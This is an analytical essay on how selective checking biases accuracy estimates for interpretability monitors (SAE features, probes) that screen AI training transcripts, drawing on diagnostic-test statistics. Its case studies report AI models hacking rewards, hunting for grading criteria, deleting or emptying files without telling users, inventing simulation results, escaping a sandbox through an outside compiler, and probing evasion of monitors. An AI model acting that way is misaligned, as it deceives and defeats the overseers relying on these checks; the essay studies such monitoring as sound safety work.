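Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not just imagining patterns. However, the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to each collection occupying its own region of BERT's activation space. Randomly chosen directions in that space produced patterns as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern in the top texts is weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. A label based on sentences from Quora would have a high positive predictive value on Quora but a low one on Wikipedia.

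SAE features differ from BERT's neurons, but their label scores also vary with the choice of texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the collection of texts, the random selection of examples, the model writing the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on one small model, the random selection of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

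Some of this variation may be legitimate, because a feature might respond only to computer code, for example. But scores also differed between two general collections of web text, and even between random selections from the same collection. Under three of the four scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features in one selection overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another only about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier, with mean detection scores on the same small model ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections.

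The experiments tested one layer from each of two models and used a single scoring model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, a team that picked a "deception" feature because its label scored highest in one run could be relying on luck. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the random selection and checking whether the same features score highest.

### Scoring a label without reading it

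Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the test passages can reveal the correct answers. Neuronpedia, the public catalogue of features, stores fuzzing tests in which a language model sees a label and a passage with some words marked. Chen examined the tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The activating passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 97.9%. The language models that read the labels scored 83.8%.

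Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks on inactive passages were in random positions, the rule would still reach 88%. Chen also found that in the current version of the toolkit that Paulo and colleagues released, the label-writing model had already seen 10 of the 50 activating test passages for each feature.

This doesn't prove that the language models exploited the clue. In one set of tests, the rule disagreed with the correct answer on only 16 passages per model, and the models rarely followed it on those passages. Chen also used a commercial model to score 49 features on ordinary passages without the positional clue. The average score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, although the passages also differed in length and composition. The features stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. When Chen shuffled the labels,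 the score dropped to 0.01, so the model was clearly using the labels.

Chen recommends reporting every label score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label. This would show how much of a score comes from the label, but it would not expose a miss like "short" unless the inactive passages included words starting with S.

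## Transcripts and features examined only after a first filter

A language model produces far more transcripts during training than people can read. Anthropic used SAE features to choose which transcripts to read from the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to a small group of partners in April 2026. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. Section 4.5.2 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, describes the method.

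### How the pipeline narrows the transcripts

Anthropic started with a list of concepts that included reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress. An automated system generated pairs of contrasting texts for these concepts and used them to find matching features. Researchers added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

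They then sampled transcripts periodically and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that maximum fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A system built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about it. The researchers filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour and read the most concerning ones themselves.

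| Stage | What continues | What may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features | Features that match a listed concept, plus some that researchers noticed | Behaviours that activate none of the chosen features |
| Flagging transcripts | Transcripts with a maximum activation in the 99th percentile | Cases that activate the feature less strongly |
| Removing clusters | Clusters that look relevant | Real cases that resemble reading or fiction |
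| Reading | The most concerning clusters | Milder cases, and serious ones in clusters that look mild |

Section 4.5, which covers the card's interpretability work on alignment, does not report that anyone checked a sample of the dropped cases at any of these stages.

The choice of features left at least one gap. In one transcript, the model deleted a test file without telling the user. An activation explainer described the model as reasoning about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for this. They suspect the SAE was too small to have learned one. A monitor based on that SAE could not flag transcripts for grader awareness, however common that awareness was. The monitor might still flag some of them for other reasons, since a feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active when the model deleted the file.

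The percentile threshold also limits what the pipeline can catch. If the monitored transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature will flag about 1% of them, whether the behaviour occurs in 0.01% or 10%. A single feature's sensitivity therefore cannot exceed the share of transcripts it flags divided by the share that contain the behaviour. If 5% of transcripts contain deception, a feature that flags 1% can catch at most a fifth of the deceptive ones, though several deception features together could catch more.

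Using the maximum activation also favours long transcripts because more text gives more chances for a high value, just as rare false alarms on single sentences add up over a whole transcript. Anthropic describes no adjustment for length.

### Finding cases without measuring accuracy

Anthropic presents three episodes from the pipeline and mentions many more. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and eventually found it. In another, the model had a task in a web browser, decided its tools were inadequate, and found a way to run commands through the computer's application finder. Features for "security bypass" and for stealthy investigation were active. In the third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing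 was active.

Anthropic presents these episodes as case studies and as evidence that this kind of monitoring can be useful during training. It makes no claim about the pipeline's sensitivity.

There are strong grounds for using the pipeline to find cases. Anyone who reads the first transcript can confirm that the model looked for the grading criteria, however many similar transcripts the filter missed. Reading the third transcript can't confirm in the same way that the model felt anything like guilt, because that interpretation depends on the feature. Anthropic also reports that it sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline had exposed.

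The filter can also save a lot of reading. Suppose 1,000 of a million transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and a filter flags 10,000 transcripts, including 300 of those 1,000. Reviewers who read 500 randomly chosen flagged transcripts will find about 15 cases. If they instead choose 500 at random from the full million, they will probably find none. Although the filter misses 70% of the cases, it lets reviewers find 30 times as many per hour, on average. A developer who wants to find and fix problems should spend most of its reading time on the flagged transcripts.

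Anthropic also never used the feature activations directly as a training signal. Doing so might have taught the model to misbehave without activating the features, which would have made the monitor less useful.

None of this requires anyone to check the unflagged transcripts. Measuring the pipeline's accuracy does, and so does concluding from its results that a behaviour is rare. Imagine a sample of 100,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 deceive the user:

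- The chosen features respond to the deception in 700 of them.
- In 350 of those, the activation is high enough for a flag.
- Of the flagged cases, 300 remain after the removal of uninteresting clusters.
- People read the clusters that contain 60 of these.

No single stage performs terribly, but the pipeline finds only 6% of the cases. Dividing the 60 confirmed cases by 100,000 suggests that the model deceives users in 0.06% of transcripts, when the true figure is 1%. The 0.06% is only a minimum, and correcting it requires dividing by the pipeline's sensitivity, which researchers can't know without checking some of the transcripts the pipeline dropped.

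Elsewhere in section 4.5, Anthropic does call two behaviours rare, although it does not attribute either judgment to the pipeline. One is covering up wrongdoing, which it illustrates with two transcripts from employees' use of its coding tool, Claude Code. The other is unspoken reasoning about a grader during training. Anthropic does not explain there how it estimated how often either occurred. Both behaviours may have been rare, but the researchers may also have seen few cases because of where they looked.

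Two months later, Anthropic measured reasoning about graders more systematically, in a study of coding tasks used in training. The study appears in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Researchers applied an NLA to 50 random tokens of the model's own text in each transcript, rather than starting from flagged transcripts, and had Claude judge the explanations. They found that unspoken awareness of a grader was prevalent in some types of task. They also tried to measure it with SAEs but could not.

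The June result shows that a few striking transcripts are weak evidence of frequency. The April description could still be right, because the June study used a different model, the awareness increased during training, and the measurement depended on the NLA's own explanations.

### Later versions of the pipeline

For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic trained probes for its areas of concern and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. This was an improvement because the pipeline could no longer miss a case by not sampling it. However, Claude clustered and filtered only the top-flagged transcripts, and people read only the most concerning of those. Running the index test on more transcripts does not verify more of them. If there are ten times as many transcripts and reviewers have the same amount of time, the share they verify falls to a tenth of what it was. Section 6.4 of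 the June card, on the model's internals, reports no check of transcripts with lower probe scores.

One of the June findings was accidental. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model found the completed solution in a code repository's history and used it without telling the user. Anthropic does not report whether its reward-hacking probes also flagged the transcript. If they did not, the boredom probe caught a case that they missed.

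Anthropic's investigation also included misaligned transcripts found in other ways, so it may already have the data for a rough test of its probes. The share of these transcripts that the probes had flagged would give some idea of the probes' sensitivity, at least for misbehaviour that other methods can detect. Section 6.4 does not report this share.

By September, Anthropic was also applying the tools in the opposite order. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator that used an NLA to examine transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In one, the model reported the results of a simulation it had never run, and the NLA's explanations described the results as invented. The investigator also examined some good behaviour, including a long emotional-support conversation that the model handled well but the NLA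 described as a graded exercise. But a behavioural filter will tend to exclude transcripts where nothing looks wrong, which is where a tool that reads activations could add the most.

The September card also presents the rate at which a behaviour was flagged as the rate at which it occurred. According to the detailed section, automated monitoring of Anthropic employees' use of Fable 5.1 found the model working around safety restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. The executive summary states that such cases "occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", which is correct only if the monitoring system misses few cases. If it catches a quarter of them, the true rate could be up to 0.04%, which is still low but four times the published limit.

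Comparisons between models are less vulnerable to this problem. Anthropic used a classifier to look for training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done, and designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. It flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for the newer Mythos 5.1 on tasks the two models shared. If the classifier misses the same share of cases from both models and rarely gives false alarms, Mythos 5.1 misreports its work about a third as often as Opus 4.6. If it misses a larger share of Mythos 5.1's false reports, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

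For the September card, Anthropic did check some randomly selected transcripts for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test), 500 from chemical and biological evaluations and 300 from cybersecurity evaluations. A grader model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader can recognise sandbagging, we can be 95% confident that it occurs in no more than about 0.6% of the first group and 1% of the second. Random samples can support a claim that sandbagging is rare, which flagged cases cannot. However, the grader judged the models' text, and Anthropic did not draw the transcripts from those that its probes had left unflagged.

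Manual review found that a small fraction of the tasks Anthropic uses to train models to operate a computer showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, which rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic then audited every task environment in this part of the training and judged that around half encouraged some kind of hacking or left an opportunity for it. The audit covered more kinds of problem than password guessing, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the first few cases gave little indication of how much a full audit would find.

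Anthropic has since released newer models, which it announced in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so its monitoring may have changed again.

### Features tested only if they changed the most

Researchers also filter features before testing what they do. OpenAI did this to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. In earlier OpenAI work, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a model before and after such training and identified features they interpreted as personas, or characters the model can adopt.

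*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the comparison's two steps. Researchers first selected the features whose activation differed most between the two models. They then steered a model with each of these features and had a language model grade the answers, to find out whether the feature caused the bad behaviour. Steering with every feature was impractical because OpenAI's SAEs typically have about two million.

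Here, the change in activation is the index test and steering is the reference standard. Every feature that fails the index test goes unverified. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that the features that change most may not cause the behaviour, so the method may miss the ones that matter most.

Their alternative, called attribution, needs only the misaligned model. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one showing the bad behaviour and one not, and estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer:

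attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here *a* is the model's activation at a token of the prompt, *ā* is its average activation over many prompts, and *d* is the feature's direction. The gradient *g* measures how the loss on the answer changes as the activation changes. A lower loss means the model is more likely to produce the answer. The score is high if the feature is unusually active and strengthening it makes the answer more likely. The researchers average the score over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one, and average the result over many pairs.

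Suppose a feature is 2 units more active than usual, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.3 for the bad answer and 0.05 for the good one. Its attribution scores are 0.6 and 0.1, a difference of 0.5. Another feature is 10 units more active but affects neither answer, so both its scores are zero. Attribution ranks the first feature higher, but a filter based on changes in activation might rank the second far above it.

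Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested attribution on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs, using 148 pairs. For each model, they selected the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by change in activation, then steered with all of them. The attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and its features had a larger average effect.

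The activation filter must have missed some effective features, because the top 100 features by attribution included more of them than the top 100 by change in activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not identify which ones it missed. The most powerful feature they found, which they call "provocative", ranked first by attribution in both experiments. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% in one and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the other. But they do not report whether it was also among the top 100 by change in activation, so the activation filter may not have missed it.

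Attribution is a better filter, but it still leaves nearly two million features untested. It relies on an approximation that works poorly when the gradient changes sharply with the feature's activation, so it could give a low score to a feature with a large effect. The researchers also report the typical effect of steering with random features, which provides a baseline but is unlikely to reveal rare misses. If 200 of the two million features had strong effects and were missing from both lists, a random sample of 100 features would include one of them only about 1% of the time.

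Selecting features by their apparent meaning would not necessarily work better. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the "provocative" feature as long political arguments, and few people looking for the cause of bad health advice would pick a feature with that description. In the April card, Anthropic steered Mythos Preview with a large panel of features and emotion directions that its researchers expected to be relevant to destructive actions. Surprisingly, directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made destructive actions more likely. But the researchers could not learn the effect of any feature or direction they had left out.

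### Models that receive only a brief investigation

The same problem arises when the cases are whole models. Imagine a company with 20 models, 5 of which have a hidden tendency to sabotage their work. A quick screen flags 4 models, 2 of them correctly. Auditors spend a month on each flagged model, which is long enough to find the tendency if it exists. They spend an afternoon on each of the other 16 and find nothing.

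The company's records now list 2 models with the tendency and 18 without it. Two of those 18 have passed a thorough investigation. The screen did not flag the other 16, and 3 of them are saboteurs. A model had a 25% chance of being a saboteur before any testing, and an unflagged model still has a 19% chance, but the records show the same clean result for all 18. They also make it look as if the screen caught every saboteur, when it caught 2 out of 5.

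According to the September card, one of Anthropic's testing partners placed Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, but let it send code to an outside compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to read. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same evaluation.

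Anthropic rates the incident low in severity and acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught both this incident and the more serious cybersecurity incidents it had recently disclosed. The partner tested another model, Claude Opus 5, only after fixing the vulnerability, so nobody knows whether Opus 5 would have done the same.

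## Estimating what the tool missed

The surest way to avoid partial verification bias is to check every case. This takes a lot of work for 10,000 transcripts but can be realistic for a small collection. For example, the company with 20 models could give all of them the month-long investigation, instead of only the 4 that its screen flagged.

If checking every case would take too much work, the next best option is to read a random sample of the unflagged cases. Reviewers can also sample more heavily where they expect to find misses, which is more efficient but easier to get wrong. Without a random sample, they can only report a range of possible values for the tool's accuracy.

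### Weighting a random sample

In the earlier example, reviewers found 120 deceptive transcripts among the 610 flagged ones and 8 in a random sample of 939 unflagged ones. The Begg–Greenes correction avoids the inflated sensitivity of 94% by using only quantities that selective checking does not distort. The company knows how often the tool flags a transcript, because it ran the tool on all 10,000. It can also estimate how often the behaviour occurs in each group, because it read a fair sample of each. Bayes' theorem combines them:

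sensitivity = P(flag) × P(behaviour | flag) / [P(flag) × P(behaviour | flag) + P(no flag) × P(behaviour | no flag)]

The first product is 0.061 × 120/610, or 0.012. The second is 0.939 × 8/939, or 0.008. Sensitivity is therefore 0.012/0.020, or 60%, which is correct. The same calculation for honest transcripts gives a specificity of 0.931/(0.931 + 0.049), or 95%, which is also correct.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result. Each verified transcript represents all those that had the same chance of being read, so its weight is 1 divided by that chance. Flagged transcripts have a weight of 1 and unflagged ones a weight of 10, so the 8 missed cases count as 80 and sensitivity is 120/(120 + 80). When reviewers check nearly everything, the weights can be close to 1. In an example in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, 109 of 111 cases with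 the same test results were verified, so the 8 found to have the disease count as 8 × 111/109, or 8.15.

The two methods give the same estimate when a transcript's chance of being read depends only on a yes-or-no verdict. Weighting is more convenient when that chance varies from one transcript to the next, because each transcript can have its own weight.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, applied this design to AI transcripts. Their index tests were language models that scanned transcripts for signs of a flawed benchmark, such as a model finding the answers in its files. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, and they weighted each result by the inverse of that transcript's chance of being selected. The table shows the results for the scanners built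 on GPT-5.4. The unweighted figures are ratios of their raw counts.

| Flaw | Real cases among transcripts checked | Missed by the scanner | Unweighted sensitivity | Weighted sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answers | 62 | 10 | 84% | 70% (58–84%) |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 6 | 70% | 25% (13–51%) |
| Tasks passable by guessing | 19 | 1 | 95% | 93% (80–100%) |
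| Broken tools | 10 | 1 | 90% | 74% (42–100%) |

Weighting lowered every estimate, most of all for unclear answer formats, where each missed case represented about seven times as many transcripts as each detected one. The human graders could see the scanners' output, so their labels were not fully independent. The sampling would work equally well for a probe or an SAE feature.

### Uncertainty when reviewers find few misses

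The corrected sensitivity of 60% depends heavily on the 8 missed cases. By chance, another random sample of 939 might contain 5 or 12. The 95% confidence interval for the average count in samples of this size is 3.5 to 15.8. Multiplying by 10 to cover all the unflagged transcripts gives 35 to 158 misses, so the tool's sensitivity could be from 43% to 78%.

Begg and Greenes also gave a formula for the standard error, which Arifin and Yusof (2025) reproduce in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*:

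standard error = Se(1 − Se) × √[n/(n₀n₁) + r₁/(s₁(s₁ + r₁)) + r₀/(s₀(s₀ + r₀))]

Here *n* is the number of transcripts, and *s* and *r* are the numbers of verified transcripts with and without the behaviour. The subscript 1 means flagged and 0 means unflagged. For the deception feature, the three terms under the root are 0.002, 0.007 and 0.124. The standard error is 8.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 43% to 77%, almost the same as before. The last term, which is roughly 1 divided by the number of misses found, accounts for 94% of their sum. Finding more misses would therefore narrow the interval far more than any further review of the flagged transcripts.

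The formula becomes unreliable when reviewers find only one or two misses. Cronin and Vickers give an invented example of 500 patients, in which 40 of those with normal scans are biopsied. Corrected sensitivity is 77% if 2 of the 40 have cancer, and 87% if only 1 does. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because the test had missed no verified cases. One miss would have reduced the estimate to 70%.

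Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They judged the test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random person with the disease above a random person without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the test's true AUC was 0.75. People with higher scores were more likely to have their disease status verified. In five runs on the same data with about 10% of people verified, the AUC corrected for verification bias ranged from 0.55 to 0.85.

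Over 2,000 runs, the average estimate was close to the true value, so the correction removed the bias. But the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. With 60% of people verified, they contained it 93% of the time. Cronin and Vickers then kept verification at 60% but verified almost no one with a low score. The intervals then contained the true value only 67% of the time, so checking many cases does not help if few of them could be misses.

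Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, cannot solve this. If the verified cases include no misses, no resample will include any either, so every resample will give a sensitivity of 100%.

Another method, multiple imputation, fills in each unverified result at random according to its estimated probability, repeats this many times and averages the answers. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023, *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*) report that it is more robust than correction formulas in small samples. But it did worse with a small sample in a simulation by Arifin and Yusof (2022, *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*). With 200 patients, a disease rate of 10% and a true sensitivity of 90%, multiple imputation underestimated sensitivity by 10 percentage points on average, compared with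 about 6 for Begg–Greenes and inverse-probability weighting. With 1,000 patients, all three had very little bias. The choice of method seems to matter less than the number of misses in the data.

### When the sample contains no misses

If reviewers read 939 unflagged transcripts and find no deception, the corrected sensitivity is 100%. The standard error formula can't be used to measure the uncertainty in this estimate, because it would require dividing by zero. But we can still put an upper limit on the number of misses. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts is deceptive, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so we can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

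For 939 transcripts, the limit is 3/939, or 0.32%. At that rate, the 9,390 unflagged transcripts would contain about 30 misses, so sensitivity is at least 120/150, or 80%. If the reviewers had read only 100 transcripts and found no misses, the limit would be 3%, or about 280 misses, and sensitivity could be as low as 30%. In either case, the reviewers could truthfully report that they had checked unflagged transcripts and found no misses.

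Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make such a side effect seem more common than it is. The 80% figure can likewise make the tool seem less sensitive than it is, because it is the lowest plausible sensitivity, not the best estimate.

The rule is slightly too pessimistic when the sample covers much of the population. *Missing data as data* points out that finding nothing is stronger evidence when few cases remain unexamined. If the reviewers read 90% of the unflagged transcripts and found no deception, the rule would allow 3 misses. But even 2 would be implausible, because the chance that both were in the unread tenth is 1%.

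The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise the flaw whenever they see it. Mohl and colleagues allow for missed flaws when they calculate how many transcripts someone must read without a finding to show that a flaw affects fewer than 5%. A reader who always spots the flaw needs about 60 transcripts, one who spots it 80% of the time needs about 75, and one who spots it half the time needs about 120.

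### Why rare behaviours are harder

Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the tool flags 12 of them. Its sensitivity is still 60%, but a random tenth of the unflagged transcripts has a 43% chance of containing none of the 8 misses, which would make the corrected estimate 100%. One miss in the sample gives an estimate of 55% and two give 38%, so no sample of this size can give the true value of 60%.

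Mistakes in choosing the sample also distort the estimate more when there are fewer misses. Suppose someone adds one deceptive transcript to the sample because a user complained about it. With 80 misses in all, this would typically raise the count from 8 to 9 and lower the estimate from 60% to 57%. With only 8 misses in all, it could raise the count from 1 to 2 and lower the estimate from 55% to 38%.

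Reviewers can use the standard error formula to work out how many transcripts they need. If they know the results for flagged transcripts well, the margin of error for sensitivity (Se) is about 1.96 × Se(1 − Se)/√*m*, where *m* is the number of misses they find. For a sensitivity of 60%, they need 22 misses for a margin of 10 percentage points and 88 for a margin of 5. The next table shows how many random unflagged transcripts they would need to review to find that many misses, for a tool with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity running on a very large stream of transcripts.

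| Share of transcripts with the behaviour | Unflagged transcripts for ±10 points | Unflagged transcripts for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,600 | 10,400 |
| 0.2% | 26,000 | 105,000 |
| 0.02% | 263,000 | 1,050,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as much reading, and a behaviour ten times rarer takes about ten times as much. Reading 26,000 transcripts would take one person more than three years. Mohl and colleagues wanted 100 confirmed cases per scanner to measure sensitivity, but they found between 10 and 62, even after deliberately checking many flagged transcripts.

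### Reading more where misses are likely

An SAE feature gives each transcript an activation as well as a verdict, and many misses may fall just below the threshold. Suppose the 939 unflagged transcripts with the highest activations contain 70 of the 80 misses. Reviewers could read half of those transcripts and one in 18 of the other 8,451, again about 939 in total. On average they would find 35 misses in the first group, each with a weight of 2, and 0.6 in the second, each with a weight of 18. The estimate would still average 80 misses, but its standard error would fall from 27 to 15.

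The reviewers must still read some transcripts with low activations. Feature absorption can leave a feature completely inactive on certain cases, such as falsified test results, and a sample taken only from just below the threshold would not include them. If reviewers suspect absorption, they could use a different tool to decide where to read more, such as a language model that scores how suspicious each transcript is.

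Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even low-risk items some chance of selection. A language model labels the selected items, and Pinterest weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection when calculating the estimate. Pinterest uses the risk score only to select items, never to label them. In three policy areas, selecting with the score increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

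Dobi and colleagues also simulated sampling that favours high scores too strongly. Making the chance of selection proportional to the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights. When they made the risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average but the intervals widened by up to 63%. A poor risk score therefore wastes reading time but does not bias the estimate, provided every item has a known chance of selection.

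### When the checked cases are not typical

All these corrections assume that, among transcripts with the same verdict, the chance of being checked does not depend on whether the behaviour is present. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It holds by design when the transcripts to check are chosen at random, but may fail when they are chosen another way.

Suppose the 939 unflagged transcripts that reviewers read are the ones users complained about. Users often notice when a model has deceived them, so these transcripts contain 40 of the 80 misses. The reviewers weight each miss by 10 and conclude that the tool missed 400 cases. Their corrected sensitivity is 120/520, or 23%, when the true figure is 60%. Specificity hardly changes, so the reviewers have no obvious sign of the error.

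The corrected sensitivity can also be too high. It would be 86% if reviewers picked short, simple transcripts and these contained only 2 of the misses.

The reviewers can correct for the bias in the complaint sample because they know which transcripts drew complaints. They could read a random tenth of the 8,451 unflagged transcripts without complaints and would find about 4 misses. Each of those 4 would count ten times, and each of the 40 misses found through complaints would count once, giving the correct total of 80. Without the extra reading, they would have to guess how transcripts with complaints differ from the rest. That would probably be hard, since Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed user reports at Pinterest correlated only weakly with the true rate of violations.

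Stahlmann and colleagues stress that one cannot tell from the data alone why results are missing. Arifin and Yusof's tutorial shows how much estimates can depend on the reason, using a study in which 2,688 patients had a heart scan but only 471 also had the definitive X-ray examination. Among those 471, the scan's sensitivity was 97.5%. The Begg–Greenes correction, which assumes that only the scan result influenced which patients had the examination, lowers this to 81.9%. A model that also lets the disease itself influence the choice gives 71.2%. This model also raises the positive predictive value from 46% to 66%, whereas under the simpler assumption selective checking would not affect that measure. The scan missed the disease in only 5 of the verified patients, and the data are not enough to determine which model is right.

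### Using several tools to expose misses

A second tool can uncover some of the first tool's misses even without a random sample. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed a study that screened 403 men for prostate cancer with an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA test. Doctors recommended a biopsy if any of the three was positive. The biopsies found 16 significant cancers, of which the PSA test had detected only 6. If doctors had biopsied only the men with a positive PSA test, they would have missed the other 10.

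Day and colleagues extended the Begg–Greenes method to all eight combinations of test results, using the men who had a biopsy to represent those with the same combination who did not. The correction raised the specificity of MRI from 51% to 79% but left its sensitivity at about 88%. They conclude that sensitivity does not change much when independent tests agree on a negative result.

There is little evidence behind the corrected figures. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests, only one had a biopsy. It found no significant cancer, and the calculation applies that result to the whole group. If it had found one, the same method would have put the sensitivity of MRI below 7%. A single negative biopsy is compatible with a cancer rate of up to 95%. The true rate was surely far lower, but that conclusion comes from medical knowledge outside the study.

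An AI company could likewise read every transcript that a probe, an SAE feature or a text monitor flagged. This would reveal cases that one tool missed and another caught. The company would still need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, because all three tools might miss a subtle deception.

### Reporting a range

If the company has only the complaint sample, it can calculate how its estimate of the tool's sensitivity changes with its assumptions. Arifin and Yusof's tutorial describes a method by Zhou that uses the ratio of the chance that a case with the condition is checked to the chance that a case without it is. In the complaint sample, reviewers read 40 of the 80 deceptive unflagged transcripts (50%) and 899 of the 9,310 honest ones (9.7%), a ratio of 5.2. Dividing the observed odds of deception, 40 to 899, by 5.2 gives odds of about 80 to 9,310, which matches the true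 total of 80 misses.

The company would not know this ratio, but it might be confident that users are between 2 and 10 times as likely to complain about a deceptive transcript as about an honest one. A ratio of 2 implies 204 misses and a sensitivity of 37%, while a ratio of 10 implies 42 misses and 74%. The company could then report a range of 37% to 74%, along with the assumption behind it. This range does not account for the sampling uncertainty described above.

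With no assumption about the ratio, the range is much wider. The tool missed at least the 40 cases that reviewers found, so its sensitivity cannot exceed 75%. If all 8,451 unread transcripts were deceptive, its sensitivity would be 1.4%. A small random sample would narrow the range. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen unread transcripts and found no deception, then by the rule of three, the tool could have missed up to about 250 more cases. Reading those 100 transcripts would take 25 hours and raise the lowest plausible sensitivity from 1.4% to 29%.

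## What happens when the reference standard uses the tool's own output

Incorporation bias occurs when reviewers' verdicts depend on the tool, which makes them tend to agree with it. Reading more transcripts does not remove this bias, and neither do random sampling and weighting, which correct only for the choice of transcripts that reviewers read.

Catalog of Bias, an online catalogue of errors in medical research, illustrates incorporation bias with PSA, the blood test for prostate cancer. In some studies of the test's accuracy, researchers used the PSA result to help decide which men had cancer. A man with a high PSA was therefore more likely to count as a cancer case, and the test's sensitivity came out too high.

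Sometimes the tool's output is the entire reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises research that used police sobriety tests both as the test under evaluation and as the proof that someone was impaired.

### How a useless tool gets good scores

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain the target behaviour, and a perfect judge finds all 100. The tool flags 100 transcripts at random, so on average 10 of its flags are correct and 90 are false alarms. Its true sensitivity is 10% and its true specificity is 90%.

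A team could combine the judge's and the tool's verdicts into one reference standard. An "or" reference counts a transcript as positive if either the judge or the tool flags it, and an "and" reference counts it only if both do.

| Reference standard | Positive transcripts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 100 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Judge or tool | 190 | 53% | 100% | 100% |
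| Judge and tool | 10 | 100% | 91% | 10% |

With the "or" reference, the tool's 90 false alarms become confirmed cases, so it appears to catch 100 cases out of 190. With the "and" reference, the 90 cases the tool missed become negatives, so only 10 positives remain, and it flagged all of them.

The same thing happens with any tool. Let F be the number of flagged transcripts and U the number of unflagged ones. Let M be the number of cases the judge finds among the unflagged transcripts, and D the number of flags the judge rejects. Then:

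"or" reference: sensitivity = F/(F + M), specificity = 100%

"and" reference: sensitivity = 100%, specificity = U/(U + D)

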